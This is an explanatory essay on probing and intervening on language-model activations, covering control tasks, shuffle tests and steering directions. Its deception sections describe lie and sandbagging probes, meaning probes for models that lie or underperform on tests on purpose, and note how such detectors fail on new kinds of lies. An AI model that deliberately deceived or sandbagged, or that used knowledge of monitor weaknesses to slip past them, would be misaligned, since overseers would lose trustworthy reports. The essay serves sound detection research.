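# When a Weak Probe Justifies Intervening on a Model's Internal Representations

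## What a probe shows and what an intervention tests

To probe a neural network, researchers record the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input, then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from those numbers. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a noun is plural, or relevant to safety, such as whether a statement is true or whether a chatbot's reply is a lie. In an intervention, researchers change the internal numbers while the network is running and measure the effect on its output.

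Many interventions start from a probe, because the probe identifies a candidate representation to change. A weak probe makes it harder to decide whether to intervene. Its score may be poor because the network barely represents the property, which would leave little to intervene on. The researchers may also have used bad labels or probed the wrong layer, so the network may still contain a substantial representation of the property that they could change.

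### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list is an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to what the earlier layers produced. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, write the step as

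$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other token positions, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum after that term is added. The MLP term is the output of a small network applied to each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers mostly add to it, information from an early layer can still be present many layers later, even if no later layer uses it.

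A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of an activation $h$, plus a constant, $s = w \cdot h + b$, and classifies the activation as positive when $s is high enough. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the classifications fit a set of labeled examples. Since $w$ has as many entries as the activation, it is also a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Researchers can also get a direction without training a classifier, by taking the difference of means, which is the average activation of one class minus the average activation of the other.

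A probe with thousands of weights can memorize a few hundred examples, so researchers score it on data held out from training. They need to choose that data carefully. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a study of what outside auditors need to check a model, includes probes for lies. The data for each model contained around 450 true-or-false statements, with 6 to 12 replies to each. The researchers kept all replies to a statement together when they split the data, so that a probe could not score well by memorizing statements from training.

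AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common metric for probes of yes-or-no concepts. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff between "yes" and "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.6 ranks the positive example higher in 60% of such pairs.

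### Three ways to change an activation

Let $u$ be a direction scaled to length one, so that $h \cdot u$ is the amount of $u$ in the activation $h$. Ablation removes that amount:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, replaces it with the amount found in $h^*$, the activation from a run on another input:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot u)\,u + (h^* \cdot u)\,u$$

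Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction to whatever is there:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha u$$

After each change the model finishes its computation from $\tilde{h}$ in place of $h$.

For example, suppose $h = (3, 1)$ and $u = (1, 0)$. Ablation gives $(0, 1)$, an interchange with $h^* = (-2, 5)$ gives $(-2, 1)$, and steering with $\alpha = 4$ gives $(7, 1)$. Only $-2$ is certain to have occurred in the first coordinate on a real input. The model may never have computed anything like 0 or 7 there, and its response to such a value may reveal little about how it normally works. Ablation and interchange can also be applied to a subspace of several directions.

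### Decodable, used, controllable

Reports of probes and interventions tend to conflate three claims about a concept. The concept is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. The model uses it if the model's own computation depends on it. It is controllable if changing it changes behavior in the intended way.

A central heating system can show the difference between decodability, use and control. The temperature is decodable from a thermometer in the hallway, but the boiler isn't connected to it, so warming the thermometer with a hairdryer doesn't affect the heating. The boiler does use the reading from the living-room thermostat. Even so, if the system compares sensors in several rooms and treats an odd reading as a fault, warming the living-room sensor produces an error code instead of a cooler house, so changing a reading the boiler uses still doesn't give control. Control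 is also possible without using a temperature reading, since someone who bridges the boiler's wires can switch the heating on at will, but this teaches them nothing about how the house measures temperature.

In causal inference, an estimand is the quantity that would answer a question if one could compute it exactly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should state the estimand for every claim about a model's internals. A probe has an associational estimand, which concerns whether the behavior $y$ is distributed differently given the activation $h$, $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. An intervention has an interventional estimand, the distribution of behavior after someone sets the activation to a new value, $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$.

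Their example is refusal, where a model declines harmful requests. Suppose the activations at some layer predict refusal very well. That layer may help produce the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode something else, such as violent wording, that affects both this layer and the refusal by separate routes. The probe's data fit both explanations equally well, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them, because none of it comes from an altered activation. Claims of use and of control both need evidence from interventions. A claim of use requires behavior to change when the component is removed or given its value from another input. A claim of control also requires the change to go in the intended direction, by a useful amount, without disturbing much else.

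Papers often blur this distinction. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods supported. That share depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes".

Language researchers have long documented that a probe can decode information a model does not use. In his review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this to the fact that researchers train the probe after the model, without involving the model's original task. He describes experiments in which a probe could learn to read a property even though it was constant throughout the model's training data and therefore useless for the model's task. He also reports two interventions with contrasting results. One group used a probe for grammatical number to adjust activations and improved the model's performance on sentences that test subject-verb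 agreement. Another group removed parts of speech and other properties that probes read well, and found that a high probe score did not necessarily go with a large loss in performance. So a probe sometimes finds a property the model uses, but its score does not show whether it has.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. When the model was instructed to answer deceptively, ablating features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to flipped between 13 and 27 percent of its true-or-false answers, depending on how many features were removed. Ablating features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 percent, and ablating random ones 1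 percent. The contrast shrinks to 12 versus 9 percent when the researchers choose the features on one half of the data and test them on the other. Still, much of what this probe reads appears to have little effect on the model's answers.

Barez and colleagues point out that even when experiments confirm that a model uses a mechanism, intervening on it may not offer reliable control. Other parts of the network can compensate for the change, and an intervention that works on one task or model may not work on another. Successful steering also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the steering direction. Joshi and colleagues call a working steering direction a control handle. It may mix several concepts, or act through a shortcut that the model does not normally take.

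*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar series of increasingly demanding criteria for robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A property is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new data of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still tracks the property after a change to the inputs it depends on. It is steerable if shifting the activation along the probe's direction makes the robot act as though the property had changed.

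The researchers studied task progress, defined as the fraction of a task still to go. A probe at the first layer of the language component reached an R² of 0.95, so it accounted for 95 percent of the variation. When the researchers swapped the object named in the instruction, a pear for an apple, the probe's output hardly changed, probably because it relied on the images alone. A second probe, ten layers later and trained with swapped instructions, did respond to the swap, but its R² was only 0.33. To test steering, the researchers injected extra progress at the first layer, using a direction from that layer. The outputs of probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from later in the task. They did not try the direction from the second probe, so this failed intervention leaves open whether the model uses progress in some other form.

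### What "weak" can mean

A probe can be weak in four ways, and they call for different responses.

A probe may have low accuracy even on new examples of the kind it was trained on. The model may represent the concept only weakly at the probed layer, or in a form that no weighted sum can capture. Barez and colleagues consider it a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that the information is absent.

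A probe's accuracy can be clearly above chance but only slightly above it. A probe that is right on 52 percent of 10,000 balanced examples scores four standard errors above guessing. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but such a small difference is statistically significant only because the sample is large. A trivial cue, such as deceptive replies being a few words longer on average, could account for the two percentage points.

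It may have high accuracy and low probe selectivity. Probe selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on a control task with arbitrary ones. A probe that scores 95 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on arbitrary labels has mostly shown its own capacity to memorize. Belinkov notes that this affects nonlinear probes more than linear ones. (Some papers also use "selectivity" for how little an intervention changes apart from its target. "Specificity" is the clearer word for that.)

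A probe's accuracy may fall sharply on new kinds of input. The lie probes in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on instructed lies, the type they were trained on, and 0.67 on other types. In one of the other types, a model changes its answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. On these lies, the probes scored close to chance for two of the models.

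When a probe performs poorly on a new kind of data, the activations may still contain the signal. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on roleplayed deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and evaluated it on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Its AUROC was 0.606. A probe trained on sandbagging examples, using a reduced set of 100 components of the same activations, reached 0.869. The activations did separate sandbagging from honest effort, but the first probe's direction largely missed the difference. Ablating that direction and seeing no effect on sandbagging would therefore reveal little about whether the model uses the signal that the second probe found.

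### Why deception makes the problem worse

People want a working probe for deception because a capable model that deceives on purpose may look honest from the outside. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, the systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be following a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a dishonest character may just be playing the role. A prompt that seems to induce a lie may have changed what the model takes to be true, in which case its false statement is honest.

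Labeling errors like these affect the probe's score. If one label in five is wrong at random, in two classes of equal size, a probe that reads the true concept perfectly will have an AUROC of 0.80. A mediocre score may therefore come from mediocre labels. Systematic errors are harder to notice because they can raise the score. For example, if the labels treat roleplay as deception, a probe for roleplay will score very well. Training labels also can't always distinguish between the concepts a probe might be reading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when the model is expected to answer truthfully and does so in every example, a probe for truth is the same as a probe for the answer the task prescribes. Yoo and Skapars had another language model label their examples and dropped the ambiguous ones. This is a sensible way to get cleaner data, but it also removes the cases that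 would be hardest for a detector to classify.

Intervening on a model does not fix problems with the labels used to train the probe. If steering along a direction learned from roleplay makes a model play the villain more often, the experiment has confirmed only that the direction affects how often the model plays the villain.

### Interventions as experiments and in use

Some uses of a probe need no intervention. The robot probe that failed at steering still worked as an alarm for stalled tasks, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found it competitive with detectors trained on labeled failures. An alarm only requires that the probe can reliably decode the information from the inputs it will monitor.

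Researchers can intervene on a model as an experiment to find out whether it uses the information a probe reads. They choose the prompts, no user sees the output, and a garbled answer wastes only a little computing time. A weak probe can be reason enough to try, because further probing cannot answer the question. The experiment needs a check that the intervention worked as planned. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a model along a direction derived from a probe that read the model's answer during its reasoning. The procedure failed a check the researchers had set in advance, and they drew no causal conclusion either way.

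Relying on an intervention requires more evidence than exploring with one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that first advises a patient who has fainted to go to the hospital, then gives way when the patient blames stress. A developer could build a steering direction from contrasting pairs of firm and yielding replies and add it at every step of every conversation. Joshi and colleagues accept that an unexplained effect may be good enough for exploration, but hold that safety-critical use requires asking why it works and when it will stop working. The developer would need evidence that the steering works for patients whose messages look nothing like the contrasting pairs, and that the chatbot can still change its advice when a patient corrects a real mistake.

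## Testing whether a weak signal is real

A weak probe's score may come from chance, from something in the data that correlates with the concept, or from the probe's capacity to memorize. Researchers can check for all three without changing the model's computation, and most of the checks only require retraining a small classifier.

### Sampling error

Suppose a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.63 on 60 positive and 60 negative held-out examples. A formula that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982 estimates how much such a score would vary from one sample of examples to the next. For an AUROC of $A$ on $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, the standard error is

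$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_+ \, n_-}}$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ approximates the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Here $Q_1$ is 0.460 and $Q_2$ is 0.487. The numerator comes to 9.26, the denominator is 3,600, and the standard error is about 0.05.

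The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 0.53 to 0.73. It excludes 0.5, the score expected from guessing, but includes both a signal too weak to matter and a fairly useful one. Halving the standard error takes four times the data, so with 240 examples of each class, the interval would be 0.58 to 0.68.

The formula assumes that the examples are independent. If the 120 examples are ten replies to each of 12 statements, they may carry little more information than 12 examples would. The formula also treats the probe as fixed, although different training data would have produced a different probe. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with other random seeds and data splits.

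### Searching across layers and heads

Researchers rarely train just one probe. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a study of whether models represent the difference between being tested and being deployed, uses 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers. Other studies probe every attention head, and a model can have a thousand or more of these units, which move information between token positions within a layer.

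With 60 examples per class, a probe that detects no signal has an average score of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.053. The best of 40 such probes would score about 0.61 on average if their errors were independent, and the best of 1,000 about 0.67. So the 0.63 is no better than noise if someone found it by trying every head in a model, but it would be decent evidence if they had chosen the layer beforehand, because chance produces a score that high less than 1 percent of the time.

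Testing many points without correcting for the number of tests can make noise look like a signal. In a well-known example from neuroscience, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed it photographs of people. They tested thousands of points in the scan without this correction, and a few appeared to respond to the photographs.

A correction based on the maximum score works as follows:

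1. Shuffle the labels once, and retrain the probes at every layer on the shuffled labels.
2. Keep only the highest score.
3. Repeat this many times, say 1,000, to learn how high the best score gets by chance.
4. Compare the best real score with these. If $k$ of $B$ shuffles match or exceed it, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$.

The simpler Bonferroni correction multiplies each layer's p-value by the number of layers. This is stricter than necessary because neighboring layers share most of their residual stream, and their probes tend to make the same mistakes. The maximum-score method accounts for that overlap by using the same shuffled labels at every layer.

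*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of prompts that set off a divergent kind of response in a 70-billion-parameter model, compared each layer with its own 200 shuffles. From layer 16 onward, the real accuracy beat all 200, for a p-value of about 0.005. That is the lowest value 200 shuffles can give, and a Bonferroni correction for 20 layers would raise it to 0.1. The maximum-score method could still have reached 0.005 with the same shuffles. The choice of method hardly matters in this case, because balanced accuracy stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, but it could determine whether a weak probe's result counts as significant. A run of neighboring layers that all score 0.63 is also weaker confirmation than it looks, since one accident of sampling can show up in all of them.

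Another option is to choose the layer using one part of the data and report the score on another. The evaluation-awareness researchers used one dataset to pick the best probe from each of their six training sets, then ran further tests only on those six. Splitting the data makes the score less precise. With 120 examples, using half for each step raises the standard error from 0.05 to 0.07.

### Shuffling within groups

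A shuffle test can show that labels and activations are related, but the relation may have nothing to do with the concept. For instance, half the examples might come from a forum, where 80 percent are positive, and half from a textbook, where 20 percent are. A probe that only distinguishes forum posts from textbook passages will be right 80 percent of the time. If the researchers shuffle labels across the whole dataset, the shuffled probes will score about 50 percent, and this probe will easily pass the test. If they shuffle separately within each source, each source keeps its share of positives, so the shuffled probes can also get close to 80 percent by recognizing the source. The real probe then has to score higher than they do to pass.

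*Represented but misread* (2026) shuffled within source groups in this way when probing models for information about who wrote a text. It also trained four classifiers that had no access to the model's processing. Two used short sequences of characters or words, and one used 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. The last used the average of the input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. When such a classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the model computed anything about the concept.

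A probe on a different model can serve the same purpose. *From Behavior to Mechanism* trained an identical probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced the divergent responses. That probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, because the prompts that led the large model to diverge were also more ambiguous, and any competent model represents ambiguity. The large model's probe scored well above that, at 0.866, although its score may partly reflect a more detailed representation of the same prompts. A score of 0.70 would have been 20 points above chance but no evidence of a signal about the responses, since the small model's probe did at least as well.

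### When the format gives the label away

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that passed a shuffle test on data that could not support its interpretation. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, 750 questions from three benchmarks: logic problems meant to require deduction, science questions meant to require generalizing from examples, and questions that ask for the better explanation of two observations. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy, and none of 5,000 shuffles matched it.

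However, each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so a probe that identified only the benchmark would give the same answers. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted its predictions from the activations and probed what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, close to the 33.3 percent expected from guessing.

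Sahoo and colleagues' experiment can't support their conclusion that format explains the whole separation. The benchmark label they removed is identical to the reasoning label, so subtracting it pulls the averages of the three classes together whether they differ in format or in reasoning. Accuracy would have collapsed even if the model represented reasoning types perfectly. The researchers concede that this step may remove real signal, and they suggest a milder test that removes only the number of options and the response length. The number of options can't be the only cue, because the probe separated the two four-option benchmarks almost perfectly.

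It is safer to conclude that the original 100 percent accuracy was no evidence that the model represents reasoning types. No analysis of this dataset can provide that evidence. Shuffling labels within each benchmark, for instance, would change nothing because all the questions in a benchmark have the same label. Researchers need data in which each source includes every class.

Probes can also pick up on confounds other than format. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to judge language learners' proficiency from their writing. On a measure of agreement with the true grades, the probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on texts from the collections used in training, but by only 0.043 on new collections. The paper suggests that the probes relied on cues such as a text's language and topic. Probes for awareness of being tested run a similar risk,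 since tests often have a recognizable format.

### Control tasks

Even with well-chosen data, a probe may succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked on part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, to each word of a sentence. The probes read activations from ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers. A control task for tagging takes three steps:

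1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels, using the same activations, and test it on held-out sentences.

ELMo can't have learned the arbitrary pairings of words and tags, so the probe has to learn them. It can succeed on held-out sentences because most of their words also occur in training. For those words, it only has to identify the word from its activation and output the tag it learned.

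These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, with probe selectivity as the real accuracy minus the random one:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear one on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the random one, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorizing. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced the memorizing a good deal, but dropout didn't help, although switching off random units during training in this way was then the usual method of restraining probes.

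Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6 percent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which gives the probe a shortcut. The second layer may therefore be the better one to study, despite the probe's lower accuracy.

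A control task works only if the items given random labels appear in both the training and test data. If a probe classifies whole prompts and each prompt appears once, its test accuracy on random labels will be about 50 percent however much it memorizes. For a concept like truth, researchers could instead assign a random label to each topic or sentence template to measure how much the probe could gain by recognizing them.

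### The dispute over what controls measure

A linear probe can learn 71 percent of the random tags only because ELMo's activations make words easy to identify. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) showed this with GPT-2. A linear probe got 48.8 percent of random tags right with the trained model, and 35.8 percent after the model's weights were reset to random values. A nonlinear probe's accuracy fell from 69.6 to 45.7 percent.

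They also tried learning input vectors that make the model itself output the tag, instead of training a separate classifier. This method had the lowest selectivity of those they tested, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. On the reset model, though, it got only 13.1 percent of the real tags right, while the linear probe got 38.8 percent. Always guessing the most common tag gets 12.6 percent. So this method looks the most trustworthy when judged by the reset model, despite its low selectivity.

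Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of penalizing capable probes. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between the label $T$ and the representation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. The average loss of any probe is at least $H(T \mid R)$, so $H(T)$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the label. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound, so the best available probe is the right choice. They add that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that a simple lookup table solves these tasks optimally.

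Their alternative is a control function, which degrades the representation and leaves the labels alone. It replaces each activation with a fixed vector for the word, discarding the context. The gain is how much more the full activation reveals:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

For multilingual BERT, another early transformer, the estimated gain for part-of-speech tags was positive in only five of eleven languages, and always below 9 percent. In the other six, the estimate was negative. A true gain can't be negative, so the probes must have missed some of the information in BERT's activations.

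*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) defends the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task. The paper writes the probe's loss as $H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}$, where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. A low loss can therefore come from high information, $I(T;R)$, or from a low KL. But KL is never negative, so even a well-fitted probe can't bring the loss below $H(T) - I(T;R)$, and good performance on enough new data does mean that the representation contains the information.

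They also derive nearly identical errors for control tasks and control functions, and report that the two criteria agree closely in practice. But the rank correlations across more than 10,000 probe configurations were only 0.09 to 0.16, about as high as the correlations they got from mixing accuracy and loss. These results give little support for using any of the measures to rank probes.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, on their own view, perfect probes would teach us about language and nothing about the model, because a model's activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. They conclude that the field should study how easily information can be extracted. Ease of extraction also matters for an intervention along a single direction, because a concept that only a large nonlinear probe can find has no such direction.

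*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily a probe can learn labels from activations. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to learn the probe. A probe that becomes accurate after a few examples keeps this number low. Sending 120 balanced yes-or-no labels without a probe takes 120 bits. A probe that is right 60 percent of the time saves about 3.5 bits at best, and learning the probe can easily take more bits than that. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for reporting accuracy and complexity together, since researchers can game either one alone.

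### Untrained models

A network with random weights still turns different inputs into different activations, and a probe can often recover the inputs from them. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network, and a linear probe on the output identified the part of speech of 96.3 percent of words correctly, compared with 97.2 and 96.6 percent for ELMo's two trained layers.

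*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses untrained networks as the null hypothesis. It probes BERT for the sentiment of a text and repeats the procedure on 100 copies with fresh random weights. Only the probes on BERT's middle layers still performed significantly better when compared with these copies. If the baseline had been random guessing, structure that was already in the input would have been attributed to the model.

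Probes can score almost the same on a trained network as on an untrained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules, and an untrained copy, on the same 32,054 molecules. For drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, and the scores for the other properties differed by at most 0.036. Yet only the trained network can generate promising molecules that chemists could synthesize. The researchers conclude that such probes don't detect what training achieved.

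A probe that scores the same on a trained model and an untrained one therefore hasn't detected something the model learned to compute. But the trained model may still use the information the probe detected. For example, a trained chatbot may well depend on whether the word "not" appears in a question, even though a probe could also read that from random weights.

### Control labels for each position

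In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had models solve problems by writing out their reasoning, then copied activations from that reasoning into runs where the model had to answer at once. They labeled an activation positive if the run it was copied into gave the correct answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes predicted these labels on held-out questions with an average AUROC of 0.836 across 25 tasks.

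Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting an activation's position. The researchers trained two sets of control probes to measure this effect. For the first, they gave every activation at a given position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang gave every occurrence of a word the same tag, and the probes averaged 0.615. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate, and the probes averaged 0.552. Position explains only a small part of the real probes' performance.

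The probe for Qwen 2.5 7B was weak on questions about cause and effect. Its AUROC was 0.524, which was 0.021 below the first control and 0.042 above the second. Mehrafarin and Konstas count it among 50 probes that all beat the second control, but the standard deviation of its score across folds of the data was 0.053, which is larger than the 0.042 margin.

Even so, an intervention worked on this task. The researchers built a separate direction for each question from its own successful and failed activations. Turning the model's activation toward that direction raised accuracy from 56 to 86 percent. Building the directions required the correct answers, so the method can't be used on new questions. But the result suggests why a failed probe shouldn't rule out intervening. The probe tests for one direction that works for all questions, and the useful direction may differ from question to question.

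### Information the model does not need

A signal can pass these checks even if the model has no use for it. Belinkov's warning about properties that never vary in training draws on experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version of the task used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then probed the networks for tense on other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate, compared with 82.9 percent when the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The probe's training and test sets shared no verbs, so it could not have reached this accuracy by memorizing them.

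Much of the information came from word vectors that others had trained on a different task. Starting from random vectors instead lowered accuracy to 63.1 percent without useful tense and 63.8 percent with it. Both are still well above the 50 percent from guessing, and they are still nearly equal.

Ravichander and colleagues then built a synthetic task in which networks classified whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it considerably better than chance, and more easily in larger networks. The largest network had 600 hidden units, while the activations of a current language model have several thousand coordinates, which probably leaves even more room for information that has no effect on the model's behavior.

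## Choosing the direction to intervene on

Researchers who want to ablate or steer a concept often use a linear probe's weights as the direction. But training selects whichever weights best separate the examples, and some of those weights may only cancel out irrelevant variation. An intervention along such a direction can fail even if the model uses the concept.

### A perfect probe with a poor steering direction

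Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $y + n$ and $n$, where $y$ is the concept, either 1 or −1, and $n$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives $y$ exactly, so a probe with weights $(1, -1)$ is always right. The sign of the first coordinate alone is right 69 percent of the time, because the noise often flips it. The second coordinate alone contains no information about $y$.

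Suppose the model's output depends only on the first coordinate. A step of length one along $(1, 0)$ changes that coordinate by 1. An equal step along the probe's direction changes it by only 0.71 and shifts the second coordinate by the same amount, which could disturb some other computation.

The average activation is $(1, 0)$ for positive examples and $(-1, 0)$ for negative ones, so the difference of means is $(2, 0)$. Adding it to a negative example, $(-1+n,\ n)$, gives $(1+n,\ n)$. A positive example with the same noise has exactly this activation, so the rest of the model will treat the two identically, however complicated its computation is. Adding $(1, -1)$ instead gives $(n,\ n-1)$. This raises the probe's score from −1 to 1, the same as for a real positive, but the first coordinate, which the model reads, moves only half as far as it needs to and is now pure noise.

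Ablation has a similar problem. Removing the probe's direction leaves $n + y/2$ in both coordinates, so the sign of the first coordinate is still right 60 percent of the time. Removing $(1, 0)$ eliminates all information about $y$. Researchers who ablated the probe's direction could see a small effect and wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses the concept.

If the model, like the probe, subtracts the second coordinate from the first, the probe's direction is more efficient. A step of length one along it changes the result by 1.41, compared with 1 for $(1, 0)$. A trained model may well do this, since cancelling noise helps it too. Adding $(2, 0)$ would still turn a negative example into a positive one. The difference of means is therefore the safer choice when nobody knows which direction the model uses, provided the two classes differ only in the concept. If the positive examples are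 also longer, the difference of means will include the effect of length on the activations.

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, report a case in which steering changed a probe's reading without improving the model's behavior. They tried to reduce transcription errors in speech recognition models by steering the activations for a group of speakers with more errors toward those for a group with fewer. In Wav2Vec2, steering along a probe's direction raised the share of men's recordings that a probe at the next layer classified as women's from 8 to 99.9 percent, but the word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76 to 36.88 percent. The shift in the probes' readings had almost disappeared by the last layer, so later layers had largely undone the intervention.

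### Classifier weights and the patterns they detect

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give essentially the same two-coordinate example, with a heartbeat as the noise. They warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

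In another of their examples, the two classes differ only in the first channel of a recording, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This weighting raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true class from 0.83 to 0.92, although the second channel contains no information about the class.

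Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. A filter $w$ can be converted into a pattern $a$ by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the activations, $\Sigma_h$:

$$a \propto \Sigma_h w$$

In the two-coordinate example, the variances are 5 and 4 and the covariance is 4, so

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

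The result is the direction of the difference of means. The Fisher discriminant, a standard linear classifier, has weights $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. Converting these weights into a pattern always gives a multiple of $\Delta\mu$, so researchers can subtract the class means without training a classifier. If the noise is equally large in every direction, the weights and the pattern point in the same direction, so researchers can use either.

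The argument shows how a concept appears in the activations but not which direction a particular network responds to, so researchers have to compare candidate directions by experiment.

### Comparing probe weights with the difference of means

In an early comparison, *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found that the difference of means steered better than the probe's weights. They trained a probe on every attention head of the language model LLaMA-7B, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes, moving each head's output by a set number of standard deviations along a "truthful" direction. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

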